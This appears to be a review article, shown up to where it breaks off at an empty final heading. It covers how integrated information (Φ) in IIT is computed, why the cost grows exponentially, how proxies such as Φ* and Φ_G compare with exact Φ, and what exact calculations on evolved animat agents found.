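# Approximating integrated information (Φ) in artificial neural networks and simulated agents

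## What is Φ, and why can it not be computed for large networks?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with collaborators. Its proponents start from properties they believe every experience has, such as being a single whole, and derive conditions that any physical system must meet to have experiences. The central condition is that the system as a whole must constrain its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. Φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how far a system meets this condition, and according to IIT it corresponds to the amount of consciousness the system has. Under IIT, one could therefore in principle calculate the consciousness of a brain or a computer. In practice, exact calculation is limited to networks of about a dozen units, and critics argue that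 Φ is not even well defined for real physical objects.

### The whole and its parts

The calculation starts from a network of units that all update together at discrete time steps. In the simplest case, each unit is either on or off. The network's *state* is which units are on, so n binary units have 2^n possible states. Its *transition probability matrix* is a table of the probability of each next state given each present state. To fill in the table, one puts the network into every state in turn and records what follows.

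*Entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. It is one bit for a fair coin, and n bits for n binary units when all states are equally likely. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Y is a network's present state and X is its state a fixed time earlier, this is called time-delayed mutual information. A *partition* divides the units into parts, and cutting the network along a partition means removing the influence of one part on another.

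Two units, A and B, are enough to show the idea. In one network each unit copies the other, and in a second each unit copies itself.

| Present state (A, B) | Next state, copying each other | Next state, copying themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose all four states were equally likely one step ago. In both networks, the pair's present state completely determines its previous state, so the whole carries 2 bits about its past. If A and B copy each other, each unit's present state came from the other unit and carries no information about its own past. The parts carry 0 bits, so 2 − 0 = 2 bits are integrated. If each unit copies itself, each carries 1 bit about its own past, so 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits are integrated.

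The result depends on the assumption that all states are equally likely. If two units that copy each other both start off, they stay off forever, and someone who only watched them would find no entropy and therefore no information. IIT's proponents want to capture what the units can do to one another, whatever states the network tends to visit, so they weight all states equally, as if an experimenter had set the network into each one.

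### The calculation in IIT 3.0

This subtraction is a whole-minus-sum measure. IIT's own definitions are more elaborate and give different numbers. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard program for IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory. The program works on a network in one particular state. For the mutual copiers, with A on and B off, the calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

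The first step in computing Φ is to work out how the present state of each group of units (here A, B, and the pair AB) constrains the past and future states of other groups. A is on, so B must have been on one step earlier and will be on one step later. The next step is to cut the group off from the units it constrains and measure how far the probabilities shift. IIT 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of units that must flip. When A is cut off from B, B's previous state is equally likely to be on or off. Half the probability has to move by one flip, so the distance is 1/2. The distance for B's next state is also 1/2.

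There are many ways to cut a larger group, and only the least damaging cut counts. If a group constrains several different sets of units, we use the set for which the least damaging cut does the most damage. If the values for cause and effect are both above zero, the group is a *concept*, and its integrated information is the smaller of the two values. So A and B are concepts, each with integrated information of 1/2. The pair AB is not a concept, because it constrains nothing beyond what A and B constrain separately.

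Next, one cuts the system itself in one direction, say from A to B, by replacing the signal B receives from A with random noise. A then has no effect and B has no cause. A concept needs a cause and an effect, so both concepts vanish. Each lost concept adds to the total its integrated information, here 1/2, times the distance its probabilities move in returning to the unconstrained baseline. That distance is 1/2 for the cause plus 1/2 for the effect, so each concept adds 1/2 × 1 and the total is 1. Cutting from B to A gives the same total. The pair therefore has Φ = 1 under IIT 3.0, compared with 2 bits from the simple subtraction. Hanson and Walker (2023) list the same Φ value for the pair in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*.

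For a bigger network, one tries every such cut to find the one that does the least damage, called the minimum information partition. That damage is the Φ of the set of units. One then repeats the procedure for every other subset of units, with the units outside the subset frozen in their present states. The subset with the highest Φ is the main complex, and any overlapping subset with a lower value is excluded. In the worked example of Mayner and colleagues, an OR gate, an AND gate and an XOR gate feed one another, and only the OR gate is on. Six of the seven possible groups of gates are concepts. The least damaging cut severs the connections from the OR and AND gates to the XOR gate, and Φ is 1.92.

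In a network of any size, Φ for the network as a whole is zero if signals from some unit can never reach some other unit, even through the units in between. Checking for this takes almost no computing. Φ is zero in such a network because there is a one-way cut that removes no connections and so does no damage. The rule applies to the two self-copiers and to every purely feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output.

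*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single measure of IIT 3.0 with two. System integrated information, φ, measures how much of a system's power over its own past and future is lost under the minimum partition, and it determines which set of units counts as one system. One then identifies the *distinctions* that system specifies, which are roughly the concepts of IIT 3.0, and the *relations*, which are the ways the distinctions overlap. Φ is now the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. It no longer measures the loss under a partition, so Φ values from IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 are not on the same scale.

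### What the calculation costs

The loops are nested, and each grows exponentially. Hanson and Walker count the iterations for IIT 3.0. A system of n units has about 2^n one-way cuts. After each cut, the program must re-examine all 2^n − 1 groups, and each group takes about 2 × 3^n comparisons between severed and unsevered probabilities. This gives on the order of 12^n comparisons for one candidate system. Every subset of the network is also a candidate, so the total is about 13^n.

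Mayner and colleagues give a much steeper formula, n × 53^n. Hanson and Walker could not reconcile it with their own count, and suggest that it may cover more kinds of partition or count smaller operations. The published run times are closer to the lower figure. On 32 processor cores, PyPhi took about 1 second for a ring of three units, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. The run time therefore grew roughly 9,900 times from three units to seven, compared with about 29,000 times under the 13^n count and about 18 million times under the n × 53^n formula. This is only weak evidence for the 13^n count, because a ring has few connections, which lets the program skip work.

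On either count, computing Φ for large networks is infeasible. Going from 10 units to 20 multiplies the work by about 1.4 × 10^11 on the lower count and by 3.5 × 10^17 on the higher one. If ten units took an hour, twenty would take about 16 million years on the lower count. Faster hardware helps very little, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle fewer than three extra units in the same time. The input also becomes unmanageable, because the transition table for 50 binary units has about 10^15 rows.

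Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit for computing Φ at about 10 to 12 units. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) give the same limit in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, and add that researchers have reached 20 or 30 units by making special assumptions about the network. Simulated agents whose brains have only a few logic gates are well below the limit, which is why much of the exact work is on them.

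Newer software does not seem to have raised the limit much. As of July 2026, the released version of *PyPhi* still computed IIT 3.0, and the version for IIT 4.0 was in development. The project page gives no new maximum size, but it lists a way to calculate an upper bound on Φ without the full computation, based on 2024 work by Zaeemzadeh and Tononi. This bound could show that a large network's Φ is low, but not that it is high. IIT 4.0 is also not obviously easier to compute. Four units can have up to 15 distinctions, which gives 32,767 sets of distinctions that might overlap, and five units can have more than two billion such sets.

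### Whether there is a number to compute

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that even with unlimited computing power, Φ would have no definite value for a brain or most other real physical systems. They defend the theory against several common criticisms, but they think its mathematics was built for toy networks and does not work outside them.

They start from the point that a physical object does not come divided into units. Someone has to choose what the units are (molecules, neurons, patches of cortex), how long a time step lasts, and what counts as a state of a unit. IIT's principled answer is that the right description is the one that maximises integrated information. Finding it means comparing all possible descriptions, and according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to do so. PyPhi does not perform this search. Its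 designers say the program assumes the user has already supplied the network at the scale where Φ is highest.

Many of the descriptions also have memory, meaning that the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. The formulas, however, require the probability of the next state given the present state alone. IIT also requires the probabilities of how one part would evolve if nothing were known about the present state of another part. For a memoryless system, these can be calculated by treating all present states of the other part as equally likely, but for a system with memory, the history must also be specified. One proposal is to treat all past histories as equally likely, but the result does not always converge as more history is included, and a random walk is one case where it fails. Because brains have memory under the descriptions that modellers typically use,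 Barrett and colleagues conclude that the IIT algorithm produces no output for brains.

Continuous quantities pose a separate problem. The assumption that all states are equally likely has no meaning for a quantity that can take any value on an unlimited range, and membrane voltages have no precise limits. One can divide the range into steps, but it is uncertain whether the results stay bounded as the steps get finer.

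How much of this applies to artificial networks depends on whether we take the system to be the simulated network or the machine that runs it. A simulated network with finitely many states and a fully specified update rule can be memoryless by construction, and Φ is then defined for the network as described. But the network is only one description of the machine, and IIT's rule about maximising over descriptions applies to the machine.

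Even in tiny memoryless networks, Φ may not have a unique value. In IIT 3.0, a group of units can constrain two different sets of units equally strongly, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. The choice matters because the next step uses the full probabilities as well as the tied score. Krohn and Ostwald (2016) had already examined this problem in a small example in *Computing Integrated Information* when Hanson and Walker wrote a program that calculates Φ for every way of resolving the ties. For an AND gate and an OR gate connected to each other, the program returned 83 different values of Φ, including zero, whereas PyPhi reports only 0.09. Of the ten published systems they checked, only the pair of units that copy each other had a unique value. Their result concerns IIT 3.0 and does not necessarily apply to IIT 4.0, but it affects much of the existing literature, including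 any paper whose conclusion depends on whether Φ is zero.

### Proxies and approximations

When researchers cannot compute Φ exactly, they compute a substitute. Barrett and colleagues reserve the word *approximation* for an estimate of a well-defined quantity whose error can be bounded. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates a rocket's path in this sense, because one can work out how far the true path could deviate. A *proxy* is a different quantity that serves as an indirect sign, as gross domestic product does for living standards. No formula connects the two, so there is no error to bound. By these definitions, everything computed from brain recordings so far is a proxy for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. It distinguishes waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia well, but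 other theories of consciousness arguably predict that too.

Barrett and colleagues direct their complaint at proponents' claims that approximations to Φ work on experimental data, citing a 2022 reply to critics by Tononi and others. The term "approximation" is easiest to defend for small networks, where PyPhi offers two shortcuts under that name. One tests only those cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. Leaving out cuts can only make the minimum too high, so the result is an upper bound on exact Φ, which at least partly meets Barrett and colleagues' standard for an approximation. The other ignores any new concepts that a cut might create. Mayner and colleagues describe it as often accurate but state that it provides no bound in either direction, so it does not meet that standard.

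Nilsen and colleagues call a method an approximation if it takes a shortcut within IIT's own calculation, and a heuristic if it only captures an intuition behind the theory, such as the variety of a network's states. They want both kinds tested on whether they track exact Φ in networks small enough to compute it. This is a sensible way to justify trusting an estimate without a proof, and it lets proponents defend such estimates where Φ is well defined. It does not address Barrett and colleagues' objection that brain recordings have no true Φ value to track.

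The same dispute arises in recent work. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* used PyPhi to compute Φ itself, rather than a substitute measure, from neural recordings under IIT 4.0. Barrett and colleagues maintain that nobody has computed the IIT algorithm on any real physical system. Both claims can be right, because the study applied IIT's own arithmetic to a transition table at one chosen scale, without comparing that scale with all the others. PyPhi's developers, Mayner and colleagues, had warned that tables estimated from observed activity may violate the program's assumptions, and advised users to check first whether the system's next state depends on states before the current one.

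## What do Φ* and the other substitutes measure, and do they agree?

A simulated network comes with its full transition table, but a brain recording covers only the states the brain happened to enter. The practical substitutes for Φ avoid the need for the full table by using how often the system visits each state, rather than assuming that all states are equally likely. *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2016) credits this idea to a 2011 paper by Adam Barrett and Anil Seth. The measures also work for voltages and other continuous quantities.

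Exact Φ depends on what the units could do to one another, but the substitutes measure only what they did during the period observed. The two copying units that stay off forever therefore score zero on all of these measures. Each substitute also gives a single number for the whole period, whereas IIT assigns Φ to a system in a particular state. Most of the substitutes derive from IIT 2.0, the 2008 version of the theory, and all of them are proxies by Barrett and colleagues' definitions.

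### How each measure removes the parts

Let X be the system's past state and Y its present state, and let X_i and Y_i be the states of part i. The whole-minus-sum measure is

I(X;Y) − Σ I(X_i;Y_i),

which is the subtraction from the two-unit copying example, now with observed frequencies. It can go negative. Suppose two units always hold the same value. Each then carries as much information about the past as the pair does, so the subtraction removes the same information twice and leaves −I(X₁;Y₁). Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, suggest reading the result as a net balance, in which a negative value means that the parts mostly duplicate one another. That is a sensible reading, but a net balance is not an amount of integration.

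One can also write the IIT 2.0 formula with conditional entropies. This gives the same number if all states are equally likely, but with observed frequencies it gives a different measure, *stochastic interaction*, defined as Σ H(X_i|Y_i) − H(X|Y). This is the extra uncertainty about the past that comes from looking at the parts separately. It is never negative, but it counts correlations between the parts at a single moment as integration, so it can be positive even when the present carries no information about the past.

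Oizumi and colleagues require that a measure of integrated information never fall below zero and never exceed I(X;Y), the information in the whole. They designed Φ* to meet both conditions. Imagine someone trying to work out the past state from the present one. The best possible decoder uses the true probabilities p(Y|X) and extracts I(X;Y). A *mismatched* decoder uses a false model in which the parts evolve independently, q(Y|X) = Π p(Y_i|X_i). The most it can extract is

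I* = max_β [ Σ p(x,y) log q(y|x)^β − Σ p(y) log Σ p(x) q(y|x)^β ],

where the last sum runs over past states x. Φ* is the loss, I(X;Y) − I*.

The exponent β sets how much weight the decoder gives to its evidence. For two identical units, the false model treats their readings as independent evidence, although the second reading adds nothing. Setting β to 1/2 cancels this double counting exactly, so the decoder loses no information and Φ* is zero, whereas the whole-minus-sum measure is negative. If all past states are equally likely, Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0.

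Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, took a different route. They consider every joint distribution q(X,Y) in which the present of each part depends only on that part's own past, so that q(Y_i|X) = q(Y_i|X_i). Φ_G is the distance from the system's actual distribution p to the closest of these:

Φ_G = min_q Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y)/q(x,y)].

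This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One permitted distribution makes past and present completely independent, and its distance from p is I(X;Y). The closest permitted distribution can be no farther from p, so Φ_G also stays within the bounds.

Φ_G measures how much worse a model predicts a system's units from their past when it leaves out the connections between the parts. For a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, Φ_G = ½ log(|Σ_E′|/|Σ_E|), where Σ_E is the covariance matrix of the errors made in predicting the units from the whole system's past, and Σ_E′ is the same matrix for the best model with no connections between the parts. The bars denote determinants, which measure the overall size of the errors. The influence Φ_G measures is statistical, inferred from observation, and may not match the physical causes.

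The disconnected model in Φ_G is allowed to keep correlations between the parts at the same moment, which can make Φ_G much lower. For the two units that copy each other, with all four states equally likely, the whole-minus-sum measure and Φ* are both 2 bits, but Φ_G is only 1 bit because the following model counts as disconnected. Each unit's next value is a coin toss, and the two tosses agree if the units agreed before and differ if they differed. Taken alone, neither unit's next value depends on the other's past, yet the model gives the correct next state half the time.

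The comparisons below also include two other measures. *Integrated synergy* is the information about the future that the parts provide only jointly, though theorists disagree on how to calculate the overlap between what the parts provide separately. *Causal density* is the average amount that one part's past adds to the prediction of another part, once the pasts of all the other parts are known. An older version sums these contributions instead of averaging them, and the sum can exceed the information in the whole. For example, if two units both take the XOR of their previous values, each contributes 1 bit to predicting the other, so the sum is 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1 bit in total.

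### Two units with shared noise

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Each of two units receives 0.4 times the sum of both units' previous values, plus random noise with variance 1. The noise in the two units may be correlated, as if part of it came from a common source. The table gives each measure in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The synergy values follow Mediano and colleagues' rule for Gaussian systems, which takes the information in the whole and subtracts what the more informative unit provides alone.

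| Measure | Noise correlation 0 | Noise correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-delayed mutual information | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Whole-minus-sum measure | 0.086 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.861 |
| Φ* | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Φ_G | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Integrated synergy | 0.193 | 0.016 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.015 |

The two columns have the same connections and the same total information about the past, and differ only in how similar the two units are. The whole-minus-sum measure turns negative at a noise correlation of about 0.15, and stochastic interaction exceeds the information in the whole at a correlation of 0.9.

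The difference between Φ* and Φ_G is harder to judge, because both stay within their bounds. Mediano and colleagues argue that a good measure should approach zero as the noise becomes perfectly correlated, since the whole is then a set of copies of its parts. Φ_G fails that test, but it gives the right answer if integration means the strength of the influences between the parts, because the connections have not changed. The two measures are based on different ideas of integration, and this example doesn't show which idea is better.

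The older measures also fail on real data. In their work on Φ*, Oizumi and colleagues analysed 64 channels of electrical recordings from the surface of an awake monkey's brain. The whole-minus-sum measure was negative at short time lags. Stochastic interaction stayed high at long lags, where the present carried almost no information about the past. Φ* stayed within its bounds and peaked at a lag of about 20 milliseconds.

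*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) explains why there are so many candidates. In its scheme, each measure compares the system's true transition matrix with an approximation that treats two parts as separate. The designer chooses how to build the approximation (five options), which probabilities to compare and what to take as known (twelve combinations), and how to measure the difference (seven options), which gives 420 possible measures. Tegmark found that only a handful meet a minimum set of attractive properties. Φ_G and synergy do not fit into the scheme. *Geometry of Information Integration* (Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi, 2017) found that four of the proposed measures form a hierarchy. For example, Φ_G cannot exceed stochastic interaction, because it minimises the same distance over a larger set of models.

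Tegmark's comparison also shows that the whole-minus-sum measure, stochastic interaction and Φ* differ from exact Φ in a basic way. They can be nonzero when one part influences another without being influenced in return, whereas exact Φ under IIT 3.0 is zero in that case. For example, if unit A tosses a coin at every step and unit B copies A's last toss, all three measures give 1 bit.

### Larger networks

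Mediano and colleagues compared all six measures on linear Gaussian networks of eight nodes, varying the connection strength, noise correlation and wiring. To keep the comparison fair, they took the lowest value of each measure over all splits into two halves of four nodes. Uneven splits would have needed a normalisation factor, because a small part can share only a little information, and such factors are known to make results unstable.

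An earlier study had optimised their first eight-node network for a high whole-minus-sum value. As noise correlation rose, Φ* and causal density still fell, but less steeply than with two nodes, while synergy and Φ_G rose slightly. The whole-minus-sum measure no longer went negative. So a measure's behaviour on two nodes poorly predicts its behaviour even on eight.

They then compared six wiring patterns at the same overall coupling strength, without noise correlation. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures. A one-way ring scored highest on four of them and second highest on stochastic interaction and causal density. This agreement is less impressive because Φ_G and synergy ranked the networks in exactly the same order as time-delayed mutual information, a much simpler quantity that involves no partition, and so added nothing to it on this test.

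The rankings also correlated only weakly with the complexity of the wiring. Mediano and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.4 with the small-world index, which measures how far a network combines local clusters with short paths between distant nodes, and conclude that more complex networks integrate less information. But their published rankings give correlations of −0.2 for Φ_G and synergy and 0.03 for Φ*. With only six networks, these correlations are not evidence of a relationship in either direction.

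Finally, Mediano and colleagues generated random networks, 50 for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. Every measure except Φ_G was highest at an intermediate density. Φ*, synergy, causal density and Φ_G all peaked when the average correlation between nodes was moderate. Mediano and colleagues favoured Φ*, synergy and causal density because these seemed to be higher for systems whose parts are both distinct and connected. But even for these three the pattern was not stable, since Φ* increased with noise correlation on the random networks but decreased with it on two nodes.

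The preference also rests on a standard from early versions of IIT, which linked integrated information to a balance of distinctness and connection. Later versions instead link it to whether a system's causal powers are irreducible. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge this change and warn against treating any of their measures as an approximation to IIT's own Φ.

Finding the minimum information partition becomes hard again in larger networks. Eight nodes have only 35 even splits. Mediano and colleagues say the computation needed to search them scales as n², but the number of even splits grows exponentially and reaches 92,378 for 20 nodes. Mediano and colleagues also describe two faster methods. Toker and Sommer use clustering to pick out a few promising partitions, which makes networks of hundreds of nodes manageable. Hidaka and Oizumi developed an efficient exact search, but it works only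 for the mutual information between parts at a single moment. For the monkey recordings, Oizumi and colleagues avoided the search by treating each of the 64 channels as its own part, which gives an upper bound on Φ* over all partitions.

### Comparison with exact Φ

None of this shows whether the substitutes track Φ. Nilsen and colleagues tested that directly on 2,032 random networks of three to six units, for which they could compute Φ under IIT 3.0. Each unit switched on when its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. To produce data for the measures that need recordings, they started each network from every possible state in turn. These data cover everything the network can do, so the test is more generous than one based on any real recording.

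Values from PyPhi's two shortcuts correlated above 0.99 with exact Φ, but the shortcuts saved little time. *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation* (Hosaka, 2025) found that an exact calculation for seven units took more than 30 minutes on average, and that testing only the cuts that isolate one unit reduced the time by less than 10%.

The other measures give one value per network, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with each network's peak Φ, the highest value it reaches in any state.

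| Measure | Input needed | Rank correlation with peak Φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak Φ under IIT 2.0 | Full transition table | 0.84 |
| Number of reachable states | Full transition table | 0.83 |
| Φ* | Recorded activity | 0.82 |
| Compressibility of the activity | Recorded activity | 0.72 |
| Stochastic interaction | Recorded activity | 0.54 |

Φ* was the best of the measures that need only recorded activity, but counting the states a network can reach did as well, and that count doesn't measure whether the parts interact. Many of the networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0, usually because they had no loops, or exactly 1, typically because they had a simple one-way loop. When Nilsen and colleagues removed these networks, the correlation for Φ* fell to 0.70, and the count of reachable states again did equally well. Much of the original agreement therefore came from distinguishing a few broad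 types of network.

Networks with low Φ* usually had low peak Φ, but some networks with high Φ* also had low peak Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the measures cut a system differently. IIT 3.0 severs influence in one direction at a time, whereas Φ* separates the parts completely, so one-way influence adds to its value, as in the coin-toss example. They conclude that Φ* may be useful for comparing groups of networks but is unreliable for a single network.

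The measures based on recorded activity don't produce a value for each state, so none of them tracked Φ from one state to the next. This is a serious gap for testing IIT, because the theory ties the level of consciousness to a system's current state. IIT 2.0 does give a value of Φ for each state, but those values had a correlation of only 0.62 with the values from IIT 3.0.

### Later comparisons

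The more recent paper *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* reports no relationship between the activity of a simulated network of spiking neurons and its Φ under IIT 3.0. It concludes that Φ can't be reliably estimated from spontaneous brain activity.

Hosaka trained a neural network to estimate Φ, using exact IIT 3.0 values for systems of five to seven units. Its inputs were the connection strengths and several facts about each unit, including how predictable the unit's next state was. Its estimates correlated 0.74 with the exact values on new systems of the same sizes. When he trained it on five and six units and tested it on seven, the correlation was 0.68, and it underestimated the high values that lay outside its training range. Unlike Φ*, the method can give different values for different states, but it needs the system's wiring as input. It also has no known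 error bound for large systems, where nobody can check its estimates.

Results for IIT 3.0 may not carry over to IIT 4.0. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues evaluate the system's integration before looking at the groups within it, as in IIT 2.0 but not IIT 3.0. This might bring φ closer to the older formulas that Φ* derives from. But IIT 4.0 keeps the one-way cuts and replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p log(p/q) over all states, with a measure that uses only the state where this term is largest.

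In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) compared several versions of integrated information in simulated agents with two to four binary internal units. Φ under IIT 4.0 correlated with both φ and Φ under IIT 3.0. It correlated less well with a measure in the style of IIT 2.0, which adds up how much the rest of the system helps to predict each unit. The values were on very different scales. Langer and colleagues see even a weak correlation as a sign of consistency in the theory, given how much the formulas differ. But with a weak correlation, a substitute built to match one version could match the next less closely.

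*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy (2026)* introduces four synergy-based measures that depend on the system's current state and stay within the usual information-theoretic bounds. It compares two of them with IIT 4.0, but only in simple deterministic networks. Nobody seems to have tested Φ* or Φ_G against IIT 4.0 on a scale close to that of Nilsen and colleagues' study.

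## What did exact calculations on evolved agents find?

Researchers call simulated agents small enough for exact calculation *animats*. An animat's genome, a string of numbers, encodes the logic gates of its brain and their wiring. In each generation, the program copies the genomes of better performers more often and adds random mutations. Selection depends only on task performance, so if Φ rises, networks that do the task well must tend to have higher Φ.

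The earliest of these experiments used mazes. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved animats that had to pass through doors in a series of walls, remembering at each door whether the next one lay to the right. Across 64 runs, integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fitness. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, ran 126 more evolutions and found a looser relationship, with correlations within single runs that averaged 0.69 and varied widely. Only the minimum amount of integration rose reliably with fitness, and many animats had far more than that minimum. Both studies used a measure related to stochastic interaction rather than Φ as defined in IIT 3.0. The main complexes that Edlund and colleagues found usually included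 sensors, which IIT 3.0 excludes because nothing else in the brain acts on them.

### The block-catching game

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used IIT 3.0. Their animats had two sensors, four hidden units and two motors, and played a game resembling Tetris, in which a block falls through a world 16 units wide and 36 high. The block moves one unit down and one unit sideways at each step, and if it leaves one side, it reappears on the other. The animat is three units wide and moves left and right along the bottom. It has a sensor at each end and a blind spot in the middle, and a sensor is on whenever the block is directly above it. The animat must catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and its fitness is the share of 128 trials it gets right.

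The four tasks differ in how much the animat has to remember. In Task 1, only the larger block can switch on both sensors at once, so the animat can tell the two sizes apart from a single reading. It needs memory only to work out which way the block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can switch on both sensors, so the animat also needs memory to tell the sizes apart. Task 3 has four sizes but requires about as much memory as Task 2. In Task 4, all four sizes can switch on both sensors, and the animat has to combine readings from at least three time steps.

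For each task, Albantakis and colleagues ran evolution 50 times, each for 60,000 generations, starting from brains with no connections. They traced one line of ancestors back through each run. Every 512 generations, they calculated Φ for each state the brain had entered during its trials and averaged the values, weighted by how often each state occurred. The table gives correlations between fitness and either Φ or the number of concepts in the whole brain. They calculated each correlation across the generations of one line, then averaged the results over the 50 lines.

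| Task | Catch | Avoid | Mean final fitness | Correlation of Φ with fitness | Correlation of concepts with fitness | Lines ending with perfect fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 0.38 | 13 (7 with Φ = 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 0.55 | 22 (6 with Φ = 0) |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |

Φ was barely related to fitness in Task 1 and moderately related to it in Task 4. Final Φ was also higher in Task 4, even though the animats played worse there.

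The seven perfect Task 1 brains with Φ = 0 each had memory, in the form of two hidden units that fed back to themselves. These self-loops add nothing to Φ because a single unit can't be divided into parts. In one of these lines, feedback between units appeared early and later vanished, at which point fitness jumped. The ties that Hanson and Walker found in IIT 3.0 should not affect these zeros, because a brain with no loops between units has Φ = 0 however one resolves the ties, but the positive values may not be unique.

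In Task 4, all eight animats with fitness above 90% had an integrated main complex. The best got 125 of 128 trials right, with an average Φ of 1.13. No animat with Φ = 0 had a fitness above 89.8%.

Albantakis and colleagues also made Task 1 harder without changing the blocks, by disabling one sensor so that a single reading was no longer enough to distinguish the block sizes. The animats evolved higher Φ, and measures of the main complex correlated significantly with fitness in 36 of the 50 lines, up from 12. These counts overstate the evidence because successive generations of one line are not independent, as Edlund and colleagues had pointed out. Still, one of the four fittest animats had no integrated main complex. Disabling a motor also raised Φ, but flipping each sensor's reading 1% of the time did not change Φ on average.

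Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, later repeated Tasks 1 and 4 and found a weaker effect. They used newer evolution software that produced good brains more often, with 34 of 50 lines reaching perfect fitness in Task 1 and 8 of 100 in Task 4. Φ was still higher on average in Task 4, but by considerably less. The median was 0.18, against 0.09 in Task 1, but the top quarter of values began at 0.56 in Task 4 and at 0.69 in Task 1. The tasks differed more clearly in how often average Φ was zero, which happened in 22% of Task 1 trials and 8% of Task 4 trials. Olesen and colleagues conclude that the harder task favours having some integration more than having a lot.

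### Integration and economy

Albantakis and colleagues argue that memory and integration go together because feedback lets a small brain do more. Groups of units can form concepts of their own, which adds functions without adding units or wiring. Feedback also preserves information about past sensor readings, whereas a signal passing one way through four units is soon lost.

This explanation depends on the cap of four hidden units, which the experimenters imposed and did not vary. They grant that a brain with Φ = 0 could solve any task given enough units and time steps. They also can't rule out that four units without integration would be enough for Task 4. So the experiment supports the claim that evolution tends to produce integrated brains when units are scarce and the task needs memory. Animals face this scarcity because neurons and their connections use energy and take up space. An engineer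 who can add more units has less reason to expect the same result.

More sensors can also remove the need for integration. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) evolved groups of animats to travel between two rooms without colliding, then tested whether they still performed well in altered conditions, such as larger groups or new obstacles. When each animat had one sensor for walls and one for other animats, the more reliable groups tended to have more integrated brains. With three sensors of each kind, the animats were even more reliable, and integrated brains were no longer necessary.

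It is also unclear whether evolution favoured integration itself, even under the cap, because Φ was one of several quantities that rose as the brains became more elaborate. In every task, fitness correlated better with the number of concepts in the whole brain, including those in purely one-way circuits, than with Φ. Time-delayed mutual information also rose during evolution and was highest in Task 4.

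Integrated brains might still have an advantage when the environment changes. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) took animats that had mastered a task, some with integrated brains and some with Φ = 0, and added blocks of new sizes. When the new blocks fitted the old rules, the integrated animats lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. They report no such advantage when the new blocks were neutral to the old rules or reversed them. The integrated brains also had many concepts, so the advantage may not have come from integration itself.

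The 2014 experiment offers one possible reason for the advantage. Among all the animats that solved Task 1 perfectly, those with Φ above zero had 341 different transition tables, while those with Φ = 0 had only 60. Mutations could therefore change an integrated brain in more ways without harming its performance, which may have left more variation for selection to act on when the task changed. This flexibility existed only across generations, since the wiring and logic of each animat's brain stayed fixed for life.

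None of these experiments measured experience, so any link from Φ to consciousness depends on IIT. Albantakis and colleagues say that if IIT is right, the results could help explain why consciousness evolved. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, go further and cite the maze experiments as showing a monotonic relationship between integrated information and adaptation. That overstates their own result with Joshi, in which equally fit animats differed widely in integration. They also write that IIT takes no position on what experience is for. This makes their evolutionary account easier to defend, since it only needs selection to favour economical wiring, with consciousness as a consequence. But it also means that the animats' success is not independent evidence that Φ marks experience.

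In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares a brain that performs perfectly with Φ = 0 to an equally fit integrated brain. She argues that only the integrated one is an entity in its own right, with a boundary set by its own causal structure. In the other, any boundary an observer draws is arbitrary. On this view, whether a system has goals of its own depends on its causal structure and can't be determined from its behavior alone. This will seem natural to someone who already accepts IIT's account of what makes a thing a single whole. A critic can reply that the two animats differ only in wiring, and that the experiment gives no reason to attach this significance to the difference.

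### Agents that predict and learn

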